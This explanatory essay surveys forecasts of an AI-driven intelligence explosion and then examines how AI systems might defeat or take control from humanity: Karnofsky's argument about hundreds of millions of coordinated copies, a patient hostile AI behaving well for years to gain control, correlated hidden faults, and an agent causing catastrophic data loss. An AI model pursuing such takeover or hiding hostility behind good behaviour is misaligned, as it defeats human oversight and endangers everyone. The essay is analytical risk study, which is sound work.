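In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues asked what would happen if AI took over AI research. A summary published under the same title by the research centre GovAI defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

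Dong (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes their calculation. It uses the same number as Forethought's, r, for how fast research pays off, with estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress would then take about five weeks.

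Both conditions might fail. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology magazine, reports the authors as saying that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Dong also reports that they consider AI research unusually suitable for automation, because the physical world slows it less than it slows chemistry, biology or manufacturing. The five-week figure therefore can't be applied to medicines or factories.

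Other forecasts use different definitions. Clark's forecast appears in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), and Amodei's in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The AI Futures Project states its forecast in the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.

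| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Amodei, 2026 | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies | Perhaps in one or two years, perhaps considerably later |
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
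| Metaculus, as cited in 2025 | AI that matches people on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science | 95% likely by 2040 |

Metaculus calls its milestone "human-machine intelligence parity", but an AI could reach it by doing well in exams alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think exam results don't help predict whether AI will replace professional workers. They explain that forecasters tend to ask about narrow skills because forecasting questions need unambiguous answers. The AI Clark describes would have to do a whole job, though only in AI research. Amodei and Clark see unreleased models, and both have a stake in Anthropic's success.

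None of these definitions requires a new medicine, a factory or a robot. An AI could meet all of them without any change in how hospitals and power stations work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks 12 signs of explosive economic growth, and in June 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a takeoff. This doesn't count against the forecasts, which are about later and different events.

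Forecasters could ask about physical effects, for example when American electricity generation will double from its current level. In Binder's model this happens about four years after AI can do people's cognitive work. A panel that expected such AI by 2030 but no doubling until 2060 would be rejecting his model, and the gap between the two dates would show how long it expected construction to take.

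### Does catastrophe need new technology?

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that it does not. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he asks whether AIs could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside whether they would ever want to attack people.

His argument depends on how many copies of an AI could run at once. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds). Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million. If such copies had human skills, ran on more and more computers and worked together, they could rival humanity without being cleverer than people. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden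 Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, call this a "population explosion".

Chan and colleagues' more recent figure is smaller. According to Dong, they estimate that a leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if an AI that capable cost about as much to run as current models.

Counting the AIs as if they were people overstates how strong they would be at first. Three hundred million people can grow food and repair their own houses, but 300 million programs would depend on people to run the power stations and maintain the data centres. An early conflict would therefore threaten the AIs' own survival. This dependence would weaken as robots took over such work, which is the subject of Binder's forecast.

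The AIs would also need chips, which come from a few advanced factories with suppliers in many countries. A war that broke these supply chains would stop production. But installed chips could keep working for years, so the shortage would limit how long a hostile system could last more than how much harm it could do early on.

People would also resist. They control the land, the weapons and the electricity supply, and AIs that remained loyal could help them. How much those AIs could help depends on whether copies fail independently. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and each has a 1% chance of turning hostile. If they fail independently, about ten will turn hostile, and the other 990 or so can help stop them. If they could fail only through the same hidden fault, there is a 99% chance that none turns hostile and a 1% chance that all do.

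These objections are strongest while people still do most of the important work. *What if superintelligence is just weak* describes a later world with a billion robots, where AI runs the armed forces, laboratories and infrastructure, perhaps with some human oversight. An AI in that world would not have to invent a weapon or win a war to gain control, because people would already have handed most of it over. The essay compares today's AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should think about how large it will be in a year.

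So ordinary robots and human-level AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but only if people deployed a great many of them and the AIs had serious, widely shared faults.

### What slow experiments would change

If powerful new technology needs many experiments, people get more warning. Suppose an AI designs a new kind of machine that needs five rounds of testing, each taking six months, and then a factory that takes two years to build. People would have four and a half years between the design and the first machine, or two years if the AI could skip the tests.

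Much of this work would also be visible. Satellites can photograph new factories and power lines, and suppliers keep records of what they sell. A biology laboratory is harder to judge because the building looks much the same whatever happens inside. Progress in software may leave no outward sign. InfoCom reports that Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside the leading AI companies and make those companies report how much of their research is done by AI.

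Slow construction would leave time to correct mistakes. A company that finds a fault in its first 100 robots can recall them, but it would struggle to recall a billion. Barnett and colleagues expect this kind of gradual correction.

Extra time helps only if people use it, and competition could discourage that. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. A country that stopped for two years to investigate a fault might fear falling that far behind. Slow experiments would also delay defences, such as a vaccine against a new disease.

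A patient AI could also use the time, because a program doesn't age and people would probably give it more control if it behaved well for ten years. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would have us suspect that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is a poisoner. They are right that good behaviour is usually some evidence of good intentions.

An AI's good behaviour is stronger evidence that it isn't hostile if a hostile AI would often give itself away. If a hostile AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving itself away each day, 1,000 days of good behaviour would cut the odds that the AI was hostile by a factor of about 2.7. If such an AI would never give itself away, no number of good days would change the odds. Wide deployment provides more chances to catch a hostile AI, but it also gives that AI more power if nobody catches it.

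A widely deployed AI system could also do great harm without any plan. Narayanan and Kapoor, who mostly expect ordinary safety measures to work, describe an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic loss of data. They treat this as a danger of concentrated power and recommend spreading control among many systems. Slow experiments would not prevent such a failure, because the agent would use devices people already owned.
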